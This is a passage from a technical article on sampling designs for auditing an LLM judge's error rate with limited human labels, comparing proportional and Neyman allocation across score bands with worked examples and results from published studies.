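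In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) reported larger gains from combining the two methods, applying PPI++ within ten score bands. On Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries, PPI++ alone made confidence intervals about 10% narrower than human labels alone, and the stratified version made them up to 20% narrower. On AttributedQA, the figures were about 20% and 30%. They also proved that with proportional allocation, stratifying never increases the variance of PPI++ in large samples. But they didn't compare their method with a plain average of human labels from the same bands, so their results don't show how much the correction itself contributed.

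A correction is more useful when the strata do not depend on the score. glide's *Stratified data*, a tutorial for a Python library, simulates a judge that looks for hallucinations in 4,400 customer conversations from three regions. It divides 400 human labels between the regions in proportion to their size. With a PPI++ correction in each region, the estimate is as precise as one from 603 human labels without it. The regions do not show which conversations the judge flagged, so the correction adds a lot of information. Splitting each region by the judge's verdict should give a similar gain in principle. However, the simulated judge flags only 22 of the 1,100 North American conversations, about 2%, and just two of those would get a label at the same sampling rate, so a correction is more practical in a case like this.

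### How many bands, and where to cut them

The first few bands bring most of the benefit. In the table above, going from four bands to ten lowers the standard error by only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues found that, with 5% of each pool labelled, two bands reduced the MSE for HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores by 30%, and five bands reduced it by 38%.

Ten bands did slightly worse than five in that case, at 36%. Four task types with ten bands each made 40 strata, and the study required at least two labels per stratum. With 100 labels in total, thirty strata received exactly two each, and the other ten shared the remaining 40. This minimum probably pulled labels away from the larger strata, so the allocation was no longer proportional. The loss in precision was small, but two labels are too few to estimate how much outcomes vary within a stratum. If the judge is wrong on 4% of a band's outputs,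 two labels from that band will show the same outcome 92% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. The auditor would usually report too narrow an interval.

More bands were better when each had enough labels. With 50 labels on AttributedQA, ten bands (five labels per band) beat five bands for all 19 systems. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bands, and fewer for small budgets. An auditor who also stratifies by task or model should count the combined strata. A very rare score level can be merged with its neighbour to avoid a stratum with too few labels. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, for example, the judge gave its lowest mark for structure on only about two tasks.

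Where the edges of the bands fall can matter more than the number of bands. Under proportional allocation, the best bands are those with the least variation inside them. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* shows that finding them is a k-means problem, which means grouping values so that each is as close as possible to its group's average. In an audit of judge errors, these values are the predicted chances of error.

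Many studies sort the outputs by score and cut them into bands of equal size. Fisch and colleagues did this, and so does *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which forms its bands from the judge's confidence in its verdict. This is a reasonable default, but it can put the band edges in unhelpful places when most scores are close to 0 or 1. In the 10,000-output example, with ten equal bands of 1,000 outputs, the fifth band would contain 500 clear fails and 500 borderline outputs, and the sixth would contain 500 borderline outputs and 500 clear passes. If error rates are uniform within each of the original three bands, the ten bands give a standard error of 1.07 points. The original three give 1.00 because they separate the borderline outputs from the rest.

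Kumar and Raj compared seven ways of placing the band edges, with two to ten bands. Bands of equal width generally did best on the news articles, reducing the variance by 40% to 45% in some cases, while the worst method reduced it by only about 10%. Bands of equal size did marginally better on the second dataset, and k-means on the third. Beyond a certain number, more bands made little difference. No rule was best on every dataset, so it is sensible to start with an edge at the threshold, for the reasons given earlier, and check that the borderline scores have their own bands.

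Kumar and Raj grouped outputs by the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whichever class it predicted. In an audit, this would put clear passes and clear fails in the same band. In the 10,000-output example, this barely affects the estimate of the error rate, whose standard error is still 1.00 points. But the estimate of the human pass rate loses the whole benefit of stratifying, and its standard error goes back up to 2.24 points. Bands based on the score itself help with both estimates.

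Whatever rule the auditor uses, the bands should be final before labelling starts, like the number of labels in each.

### Labels spent on predictable verdicts

The main weakness of proportional allocation is that it puts most of the labels on outputs where the judge is almost always right. In the 10,000-output example, reviewers would expect to find 13 or 14 errors among the 450 outputs they label in the two confident bands, and about 20 among the 50 they label in the borderline band. The borderline band also accounts for 48% of the variance that remains after stratifying.

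Kumar and Raj show that proportional allocation is the most precise option only if the standard deviation of the errors is the same in every band. Here it is 0.14 among the clear fails and 0.49 in the borderline band. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that using different sampling rates saves the most human reviews when the LLM predicts human ratings much better in some strata than in others, and when the well-predicted strata contain most of the outputs. Both conditions hold for a judge that is confident and correct on about 90% of the outputs and unreliable on the rest.

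How much an auditor loses by sampling proportionally varies widely. Liu and colleagues found that even the best possible division of labels among the bands would have reduced the MSE by only 1% to 3% on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, but by 8% to 69% on AttributedQA. They calculated these divisions from the complete human labels, which an auditor won't have. To get some of that gain, an auditor has to predict from the scores or earlier labels which bands have the most variable outcomes.

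## The case for sampling more heavily near the threshold

Neyman allocation samples a score band more heavily when its outcomes vary more. It therefore moves labels away from verdicts that humans nearly always confirm and towards those where human agreement is harder to predict.

The method is named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a version that adjusts the allocation as labels arrive, with model evaluation as a central use.

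### Deriving the best split

If e is the judge's error rate in a band, the band contributes this much to the variance of the overall estimate:

(band's share of outputs)² × e(1 − e) / (labels in the band)

Adding one label to a band that already has n labels reduces the band's contribution to the variance by about (share)² × e(1 − e) / n². In the 10,000-output example, proportional allocation gives the borderline band 50 labels and the clear fails 225. Moving one label from the clear fails to the borderline band removes about 12 times as much variance as it adds.

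The auditor should keep moving labels until one more would be worth the same in every band. At that point, share × √(e(1 − e)) / n is equal across the bands, so

labels in a band ∝ band's share of outputs × √(e(1 − e))

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing by the size of the band gives

sampling rate ∝ √(e(1 − e))

Fisch and colleagues derive the same rule for a more general class of estimates by minimising the total variance for a fixed number of labels.

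| Score band | Standard deviation of errors | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman | Sampling rate, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fails | 0.14 | 225 | 157 | 3.5% |
| Borderline | 0.49 | 50 | 122 | 12.2% |
| Clear passes | 0.20 | 225 | 221 | 4.9% |

The borderline band now gets 24% of the labels, though it contains only 10% of the outputs. Nearly all of its extra labels are taken from the clear fails. The standard error falls from 1.00 to 0.90 percentage points. Proportional allocation would need about 625 labels to match that, and simple random sampling would need about 780.

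With the best split, the variance is

(sum over bands of share × √(e(1 − e)))² / n

where n is now the total number of labels. Proportional allocation has a variance of (sum over bands of share × e(1 − e)) / n. The difference between the two, multiplied by n, is the variance of the bands' standard deviations, with each band weighted by its share of outputs. Neyman allocation therefore gains nothing when all the standard deviations are equal, and it gains more the further apart they are.

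### Why the rule uses a square root

The judge's error rate is 20 times as high in the borderline band as among the clear fails, but the best sampling rate is only 3.5 times as high. This is because the best sampling rate depends on the standard deviation, which rises steeply when errors are rare and levels off well before the error rate reaches 50%.

| Error rate in the band | Sampling rate, relative to a band with 50% errors |
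|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 2% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 0.2% | 0.09 |

An auditor who forgot the square root and made each band's sampling rate proportional to its error rate, e, would label 67 clear fails, 299 borderline outputs and 134 clear passes. The standard error would be 1.12 points, the same as for a simple random sample. The two are equal for any set of error rates. When the number of labels in each band is proportional to share × e, the band contributes share × (1 − e) × (overall error rate) / n to the variance, and these contributions add up to the variance of a simple random sample.

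The auditor doesn't need to use the exact optimum. The split of 150, 200 and 150 from the earlier weighting example gives a standard error of 0.95 points, which is still lower than with proportional allocation.

The rule is symmetrical around an error rate of 50%, so "near the threshold" is shorthand for the scores where the human verdict is hardest to predict. As shown earlier, these lie around 0.5 for a calibrated score, even if the threshold is 0.8.

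### When confident verdicts are nearly always right

Suppose the judge is wrong on only 0.2% of the outputs in both confident bands. Those 9,000 outputs contain 18 errors, while the 1,000 borderline outputs still contain 400. Proportional allocation would put 450 labels in the confident bands, where the expected number of errors found is about one. Neyman allocation puts 275 labels, or 55% of the total, in the borderline band. Its standard error is 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.72 for proportional allocation and 0.90 for simple random sampling.

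The next table varies the error rate in the confident bands and keeps the borderline rate at 40%.

| Error rate, both confident bands | Borderline band's share of labels | Standard error, proportional | Standard error, Neyman | Labels proportional allocation needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 22% | 1.08 points | 1.01 points | 577 |
| 2% | 28% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 680 |
| 1% | 35% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 857 |
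| 0.5% | 44% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1,126 |
| 0.2% | 55% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 1,621 |

The case for sampling heavily near the threshold depends mainly on how often the judge is wrong when it is confident. If that error rate is 4%, Neyman allocation saves the auditor 77 labels. If it is 0.2%, the auditor would need more than three times as many labels to get the same precision without Neyman allocation. The error rate in the borderline band matters much less. If it were 20% instead of 40%, Neyman allocation would still cut the variance by 64% in the 0.2% case, compared with 69%.

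### Setting the rates before any labels exist

The formula needs each band's error rate, which is what the audit is trying to measure. If the score is calibrated, the auditor can use it to predict how much the human labels will vary. An output with score s has a human label with variance s(1 − s). For a whole band, Fisch and colleagues use

implied variance = average of s(1 − s) in the band + variance of s in the band

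The average of s(1 − s) measures the uncertainty about each output's own label, and the variance of s measures how much the outputs differ from one another. Their sum is the variance of the band's labels, which for pass-or-fail labels simplifies to m(1 − m), where m is the band's average score. The auditor then allocates labels to each band in proportion to its share of outputs times the square root of this variance.

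In the 10,000-output example, a calibrated judge's scores would average 0.02 among the clear fails and 0.96 among the clear passes. If the borderline scores were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, splitting that band at a threshold of 0.5 would give two halves averaging 0.4 and 0.6. The implied variances are 0.0196 for the clear fails, 0.24 for each borderline half and 0.0384 for the clear passes. These are the true values, so the auditor would find the best allocation without any human labels.

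A poorly calibrated score would make the split worse but would not bias the stratified estimate. The large-sample guarantee that Fisch and colleagues prove for their confidence intervals also holds whether or not the score is calibrated.

They tested this allocation against a proportional one, using ten score bands and the PPI++ correction in both cases. On the Seahorse summaries, 300 labels with the score-based allocation gave an interval about as narrow as 600 labels did without using scores. Most of that improvement came from the bands and the correction, and the allocation added a smaller amount, as it did on AttributedQA. The allocation helped more on Galaxy, a set of 16,743 telescope observations used to estimate the share of spiral galaxies. There it narrowed the intervals further, by about 10% of the width they had without scores.

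Fisch and colleagues also tried the method with an LLM judge on Chatbot Arena, using the average of ten Gemini Ultra verdicts as the score. These averages were poorly calibrated. The allocation still worked well with few labels but became too aggressive as the sample grew. They suggest recalibrating such scores or moderating the sampling rates.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* tested the same formula for estimating an image classifier's accuracy, a target more similar to a judge's error rate. The researchers calibrated the confidence of a larger, more accurate model on labelled images, then used it to predict where the classifier would be wrong. With these predictions, Neyman allocation was always at least as precise as simple random sampling, and on some tasks its MSE was less than a tenth as large.

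The study also shows that the advantage of Neyman allocation over proportional allocation depends on how well the classifier's confidence tracks its accuracy. On car photographs, proportional allocation used many labels on confident predictions that were mostly right, and Neyman allocation gave a much more precise estimate. On frames from simulated environments, the classifier was about equally confident whether it was right or wrong, so the two allocations were nearly the same. The paper recommends proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation when the predictions are well calibrated.

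The implied variance also has to match the kind of label reviewers give. Liu and colleagues point out that a guaranteed tie and an even chance of a win or a loss both average 0.5, but their variances are 0 and 0.25. If a judge gives a win probability w and a tie probability t, and a tie counts as half a win, then s = w + t/2 and the variance is w + t/4 − s². If the label is the average of r independent pass-or-fail votes, the variance for one output is s(1 − s)/r. Using s(1 − s) in either case would overestimate the variance of the labels.

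### Selecting outputs one at a time

An auditor can also give every output its own sampling rate. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed a method that starts from a model's prediction for every item and uses human labels to correct it. In an audit, the prediction would be the judge's verdict, coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let π be the chance that the auditor labels a particular output, and let L be 1 if the output is labelled and 0 if not. The estimated human pass rate is the average over all outputs of

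verdict + L × (human label − verdict) / π

Dividing by π weights the labelled outputs as in a stratified sample, so the estimate stays unbiased provided π is never zero.

For a binary label, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of a pass. The value is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. They make π proportional to u and scale it so that the expected number of labels fits the budget.

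They also derive the best rule, which makes π proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between label and prediction. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the squared gap is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the best π is proportional to √e. If p is calibrated and the threshold is 0.5, u equals 2e, so sampling in proportion to u means sampling in proportion to e rather than √e. As with the bands, this gives no gain over equal sampling rates.

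Their practical method corrects most of this by mixing in some equal-rate sampling:

π = (1 − τ) × (rate based on u) + τ × (equal rate)

where τ is between 0 and 1. Zrnic and Candès added the mix for a different reason. If a model is wrong about an output but reports almost no uncertainty, π is tiny, and that output gets a huge weight on the rare occasions when someone labels it. But mixing also raises the lowest rates and lowers the highest, which brings them closer to the square-root rule. In the 10,000-output example, setting τ to 0.5 and using each band's true error rate would reduce the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rates by 29%. The best rule would reduce it by 30%.

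Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three kinds of data, comparing it with equal-rate sampling that used the same predictions. To get equally narrow intervals, their method needed about 25% fewer labels for approval rates in a survey after the 2020 US presidential election, 20% to 25% fewer for a study of protein structure, and over 60% fewer for the relationship between age and income in census data. But when they trained the survey model on only ten responses, selecting by its uncertainty worked worse than equal-rate sampling.

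Later work addresses that weakness. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure and adapts the sampling for cases where the measurements are poor. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, describe the original method as brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy. They instead consider rules that change smoothly with the uncertainty score and learn the one that gives the lowest variance.

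For an auditor, the comparison with score bands is more useful. Liu and colleagues ran the original method and the robust version on the 19 AttributedQA systems, with a budget of 250 labels each. The robust version had a lower MSE than its own equal-rate control for 18 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score bands for only four. The original method, modified to stay within the budget, beat the band sampling for seven. The robust version went over budget in about 48% of runs, and adjusting for the number of labels actually used did not change either count.

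Simple score bands thus provide much of these methods' gain over equal-rate sampling. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* also cites earlier survey research which found that giving each item its own sampling rate adds little to Neyman allocation when there are many strata.

### Gains in replayed LLM evaluations

Liu and colleagues also tested unequal sampling of score bands by itself. They kept the bands, the total number of labels and the plain stratified average from their proportional design, and changed only how many labels each band received. They set these numbers from the variance implied by the scores, which required no earlier human labels, and gave each band at least two labels.

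On AttributedQA, this lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems. The largest reduction was 49.5%, for RTR-2. In each of RTR-2's five lowest score bands, every answer had the same human label, so two labels per band were as informative as 25. The method moved labels from those bands to the ones where human verdicts differed. With 250 labels, it was about as precise as proportional allocation would have been with 400, or a simple random sample with 640 of the 1,000 answers.

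The MSE fell by 22% to 33% for three other systems and by about 1% to 10% for nine more. It rose for six systems, most of all for Post + reranking, where humans disagreed with many of the high scores. The median change across all 19 systems was a reduction of 4.6%.

AttributedQA's labels are binary, so the same percentages would apply to the error rate of a judge whose threshold fell on the edge of a score band.

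The gains were smaller on the preference data. With Qwen's scores, unequal sampling reduced the MSE on HelpSteer3 by 7.13%, while the best possible split would have reduced it by 11.09%. With Mistral's scores, the reduction was 3.0%. On AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, the change in MSE ranged from a 0.4% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

When Liu and colleagues labelled 5% of HelpSteer3 instead of 25%, the gain with Qwen's scores fell from 7.13% to 2.57%. At 5%, the minimum of two labels per stratum probably left too few to reallocate among strata.

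## How well a judge's score shows where it errs

The two views differ first on how far to trust the judge's score. Neyman allocation requires an estimated error rate for each score band before the audit has measured one, and often the score is the only basis for that estimate. If the estimates are too low for the confident bands, the auditor labels too few outputs from them.

Suppose the auditor of the 10,000 outputs believes that the judge is wrong on only 0.2% of the outputs in each confident band. The table shows the standard error of the Neyman split based on that belief, and of two other splits, under three possible sets of true error rates, all with a borderline error rate of 40%.

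| Split of labels (clear fails / borderline / clear passes) | Both confident bands 0.2% wrong | Clear fails 2%, clear passes 4% | Clear fails 2%, clear passes 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 225 / 50 / 225 | 0.72 points | 1.00 points | 1.34 points |
| Assuming 2% and 4%: 157 / 122 / 221 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Assuming 0.2%: 112 / 275 / 113 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.65 |

The allocation in the bottom row is the most precise of the three if the belief is right, and the least precise if either of the other columns is true. In the last column, proportional allocation would need only about 330 labels to match its precision. The estimate is unbiased in every case, so a wrong belief only reduces precision.

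The auditor's belief about error rates can be quite far off before it does harm. If both confident bands have the same error rate, the bottom split beats proportional allocation until that rate reaches about 2.2%, eleven times what the auditor assumed. The middle split beats proportional allocation in all three columns. So the auditor needs only a rough estimate, but it must be good enough to tell whether confident verdicts are wrong a few times in a thousand or a few times in a hundred.

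### Agreement at high and low confidence

Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found that their GPT-5 judge agreed with people much more often when it was confident. The judge read a reference story and two candidates, chose the candidate with the more similar narrative, and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. Two people independently made the same choice for 100 of these sets. The judge agreed with them 81% of the time overall, and 92.8% of the time on the 69 sets where its confidence was 5. Agreement on the other 31 sets must therefore have been about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

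If those rates held in a larger pool, proportional sampling from the two confidence groups would have about 20% less variance than a simple random sample. Neyman allocation would cut the remaining variance by about 10%. The gain is useful, but the judge still disagreed with people on 7% of its most confident verdicts, and 69 sets are too few to estimate that rate precisely.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. Its procedure starts with a cheap judge and passes a comparison to a stronger one when the first is not confident enough. On part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the procedure guaranteed over 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the comparisons. It sets the confidence cut-off using human labels, so it doesn't assume that the judge's stated confidence is accurate. An 80%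 guarantee allows up to one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong, far above the 0.2% in the example.

Older judges could also separate good from bad outputs on some tasks. In *PRECISE* (2026), which estimates the quality of search rankings, Claude 3 Sonnet gave nearly all relevant results a score of at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. Claude 3 Haiku separated them slightly less well.

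The most detailed figures come from Rao and Callison-Burch, who tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, on 5,003 judgments with human ratings. In seven of their nine sets of outputs, most criteria had three to five levels, and a verdict on these criteria counted as wrong unless it equaled the average human rating rounded to the nearest level. Jev's confidence is close to 1 when Jev puts nearly all the probability on one level and close to 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. The table leaves out the lowest confidence band, which was small in every set.

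| Outputs | Wrong at confidence 0.25–0.5 | Wrong at 0.5–0.75 | Wrong at 0.75–1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 86% | 87% | 87% | 0.49 |
| FED-Turn (single chatbot turns) | 63% | 46% | 23% | 0.70 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 59% | 47% | 41% | 0.57 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 55% | 48% | 41% | 0.64 |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 44% | 50% | 13% | 0.70 |
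| USR-TC (replies about a topic) | 47% | 37% | 20% | 0.64 |
| USR-PC (replies in a persona) | 42% | 32% | 19% | 0.63 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. Jev's confidence was informative on every set except ELLIPSE. The Decider's results were similar, and its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.78 on the same six sets and 0.52 on ELLIPSE.

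### Why ranking the errors is not enough

These figures support stratifying by confidence, but give little reason to sample the bands at different rates. Even in the top confidence band, Jev was wrong on at least 13% of its verdicts. At a 13% error rate, the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome is about two-thirds of its maximum, so the bands differ much less in standard deviation than in error rate.

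If an auditor had known each band's error rate, Neyman allocation would have lowered the variance by about 4% on LFQA, compared with proportional allocation, and by about 1% or less on the other six sets. Stratifying by confidence would itself have removed 14% of the variance on LFQA and 12% on FED-Turn.

Choi and colleagues saw the same thing when they grouped answers by a different kind of confidence, the answering model's confidence in its own answer. When they audited GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro with 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation. Neyman allocation based on the true variances reduced it only to 2.41. Most answers fell into a few large confidence groups, so moving labels between groups could help little.

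One criterion can hide a pattern that would otherwise justify unequal sampling rates. On USR-PC, 83% of Jev's verdicts on whether a reply was engaging were wrong, at an average confidence of 0.72. Without that criterion, Jev's error rate fell from 33% in the 0.25–0.5 band to 13% in the next band and 3% in the top band. Neyman allocation would have cut the variance by about 16% on the remaining criteria, but by only about 1% with the engagingness criterion included.

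The auditor could instead put the "engaging" verdicts in separate strata. In this sample, that would have cut the variance under proportional allocation by about 40%, far more than moving labels between confidence bands. This estimate relies on hindsight, but an auditor who knows that outputs are judged on several criteria can stratify by criterion before seeing any labels.

Jev's confidence tended to be a poor guide to its errors on criteria where its mistakes mostly went in one direction. Its AUROC was below 0.45 on five criteria, and on all five it gave lower ratings than people did. On LFQA's factuality criterion, for example, human raters gave the top level to 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. Jev was wrong on 59% of those 118 answers, and its AUROC was 0.41, which means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

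Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that judges may make confident errors because their confidence reflects how clearly the written criterion points to one answer. If the human raters followed a convention that the criterion doesn't mention, a judge can be confident and still disagree with them. Rao and Callison-Burch identified these conventions from the judges' errors, so they treat the explanation as exploratory.

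The two sets with yes-or-no criteria are closer to a pass-or-fail audit. On those sets, Jev's stated probabilities differed from the actual rates by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. That is fairly good calibration for many purposes, but the 0.2% and 4% error rates in the example differ by less than four points. The Decider was less well calibrated on HealthBench, which tests replies to health questions, with an average gap of 15 points and overconfidence at both ends of the scale. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as a known problem for LLM judges.

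### When the verdict predicts errors better than its probability

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting which verdicts are wrong. Three open-weight models graded how relevant documents were to search queries, using three or four levels. The queries came from three standard test collections with human judgments: a 5% sample of TREC Robust 2004, and TREC Deep Learning (DL) 2019 and 2020. Each model returned only a relevance level, and the researchers recorded the probability the model had given to that output.

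They then fitted logistic regressions to predict whether each verdict matched the human one. They measured each predictor with a pseudo R-squared, which is 0 if the predictor adds nothing and 1 if it predicts every outcome perfectly. The level the judge had assigned predicted agreement much better than its probability did.

They also counted the human labels an audit would need to estimate the average distance between judge and human levels, sampling until the 95% margin of error fell to 0.05. The stratified version used one stratum per assigned level and sampled each in proportion to its size. The table gives averages over ten runs.

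| Collection and judge | Pseudo R-squared, assigned level | Pseudo R-squared, probability | Labels, simple random | Labels, stratified by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004, Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 451 | 337 |
| Robust 2004, Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.17 | 1,045 | 246 |
| Robust 2004, Qwen 30B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 824 | 257 |
| DL 2019, Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 1,016 | 794 |
| DL 2019, Llama 8B | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1,420 | 1,008 |
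| DL 2019, Qwen 30B | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1,152 | 855 |
| DL 2020, Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 1,171 | 639 |
| DL 2020, Llama 8B | 0.46 | 0.03 | 1,534 | 748 |
| DL 2020, Qwen 30B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 1,175 | 642 |

Stratifying by assigned level saved between 22% and 76% of the labels. Adding the probability helped a lot for Qwen on Robust 2004, which then needed 115 labels with six strata, but made almost no difference for Mistral on DL 2019. The largest savings may be overstated, because the procedure stops as soon as the estimated margin is small enough, and a small stratum whose few labels happen to be alike can make it stop too early. The average estimates were close to the true values, but Merlo and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained those values.

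The savings also depended on the measure. For Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, stratifying saved up to 20% of labels on the DL collections but required more labels on Robust 2004. With three strata there, Mistral needed 1,782 labels instead of 1,298, and Qwen needed 1,512 instead of 950. The researchers attributed this to the "not relevant" stratum holding over 85% of the judgments, because their kappa estimator needs a good number of labels from every stratum.

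These results are stronger evidence against relying on confidence than against relying on score bands. The study found that judges are wrong more often when they assign some levels than others, and an assigned level is itself a coarse score. A pass-or-fail judge can also be wrong much more often when it passes outputs than when it fails them, even at the same confidence. This is another reason to form the bands from the score instead of from confidence alone.

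### Overconfident scores and the labels they misplace

An auditor who takes overconfident scores literally can collect too few labels where the judge errs, as the replayed evaluations of Liu and colleagues show. In the AttributedQA system called Post + reranking, the 100 highest-scoring answers had scores of almost 1, but humans found that the evidence supported only 77% of them. Because the scores implied near certainty, the score-based allocation cut this band's quota from 25 labels to five.

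With five labels, each labelled answer represented 20 answers instead of four. The band's contribution to the variance rose about sixfold, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 71.7%. If the threshold were at the bottom of that band, the judge would be wrong on 23% of its most confident judgments.

The increase was 51.3% for RTR + reranking and between 4% and 9% for the other four systems that did worse. Both large failures involved reranking, which may not be a coincidence. When a developer uses an automatic score to pick the best of several outputs, the selected outputs tend to include some whose scores are too high. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be careful with the top score band when the same judge, or a similar one, has already selected the outputs.

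They tested overconfidence directly by changing the predicted probabilities and recalculating the quotas. "Sharpening" the probabilities, which moved them towards 0 or 1 (0.8 became 0.94), raised the MSE in 26 of the 27 combinations of data and judge. "Softening" them, which moved them towards the middle (0.8 became 0.67), lowered the MSE in 20 of the 27.

The same sharpening would turn a probability of 0.96 into 0.998. In the 10,000-output example, the clear passes would then appear to be 0.2% wrong instead of 4% wrong, the mistaken belief from the start of this section. Softening the average score in each band would give a split of about 202, 68 and 230. That split has a standard error of 0.94 points, compared with 0.90 for the best split and 1.00 for proportional allocation.

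Softening can help without making the scores more accurate. It moved the quotas closer to proportional allocation in 25 of the 27 combinations. In one combination, it lowered the MSE even though it made the scores less well calibrated. An auditor who has scores but no earlier labels can therefore soften the scores before using them to set sampling rates.

### Why a second judge is a weak check

Running a second judge and seeing where it disagrees with the first would be a cheap way to look for confident errors, but only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 84 items, which were Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with several levels. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

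Some repeats would happen even if the judges made their mistakes independently, because all of them might be strict about grammar, for example. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong level to other outputs with the same criterion and human label. These rates predicted repeats in only 50.3% of cases. More expensive models from the same three companies did no better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's answers. The median answer of the three original judges matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 items.

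The Decider's most confident errors had a lower repeat rate, 86.5% compared with an expected 47.9%. On HealthBench, the LLM judges repeated fewer than half of them. The overlap therefore varies between judges, and an auditor cannot predict it without human labels.

A second judge also misses the largest share of the first judge's errors where the first is most confident, which is where the auditor most needs help. When Jev's confidence was between 0.25 and 0.5, the LLM judges repeated 32% to 56% of its errors, depending on the set. In the top confidence band, they repeated 81% to 93%. If those top-band rates applied to the 180 errors among the clear passes in the 10,000-output example, a second judge would disagree with the first on only about 13 to 35 of them. It would agree on the rest, which would make the band look safer than it is.

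The auditor can still use the second judge's verdicts to form strata, but agreement between judges is not a reason to stop sampling the outputs they agree on.

### When human reviewers disagree

Some apparent judge errors are disagreements among people. Under the noise model described earlier, reviewers are most likely to disagree about outputs close to the cut-off, which also tend to score near the threshold. The story comparisons fit this pattern. People agreed on 73% to 76% of sets when the two candidates came from different models and neither model had written the reference, compared with 89% to 100% of other sets. The judge also did worst on the first kind of set, agreeing with people on 68%.

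Disagreement between human annotators limits how well any judge can appear to do. In that study, the two annotators chose different stories in 14% of the sets. A judge can match only one of them in each of those sets, so even a perfect judge could not have averaged more than 93% agreement. People often grade more consistently on factual tasks, but not perfectly. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses an average kappa of 0.801 between human graders as its standard for LLM judges. If passes and fails were equally common, that kappa would mean the graders disagreed on about 10% of outputs.

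Raters also disagree about outputs on which the judge is confident. Rao and Callison-Burch had several ratings for each of 72 of Jev's 84 most confident errors, and the raters were split on 62 of them. This is weak evidence by itself, because most of these outputs had three to five raters, so splits were probably common on other outputs too. LFQA's factuality criterion gives a fairer comparison. The Decider was wrong on 29% of the 24 answers whose raters all agreed and on 58% of the 93 answers whose raters were split.

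When a judge and the human label disagree, the label can be wrong. Two of three raters gave the top factuality level to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. All three LLM judges pointed out the false claim and rated the answer lower, which counted as an error for each. On HealthBench, however, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 most confident errors, so disagreement among physicians cannot explain those 11.

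With an even number of reviewers, the rule for breaking ties also affects the judge's measured error. Two raters scored each ELLIPSE essay, and 47% of the labels came from averages exactly halfway between two levels. The Decider's ratings were about half a level too low on average when the researchers rounded these halfway scores up, and almost exactly right when they rounded them down. The same problem arises in a pass-or-fail audit when the two reviewers disagree.

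### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Suppose reviewers give the wrong label with probability r, independently of the judge, and let e be the judge's true error rate in a band. An apparent error occurs when exactly one of them is wrong, so

apparent error rate = e + r(1 − 2e)

Solving for e gives

true error rate = (apparent error rate − r) / (1 − 2r)

Lee and colleagues apply this correction to a judge's errors, and here the auditor applies it to a reviewer's. To estimate the reviewer's error rate r, the auditor can have two people label the same outputs independently. The two disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2r(1 − r). For the story comparisons, a disagreement rate of 14% implies that r is about 7.6%. The judge's apparent error rate of 19% then corresponds to a true rate of about 13.5%.

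The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If two reviewers believe the same false claim, their agreement makes the estimate of r too low. The calculation also assumes that r is the same for every output it includes, so an auditor should estimate r separately in each score band where possible.

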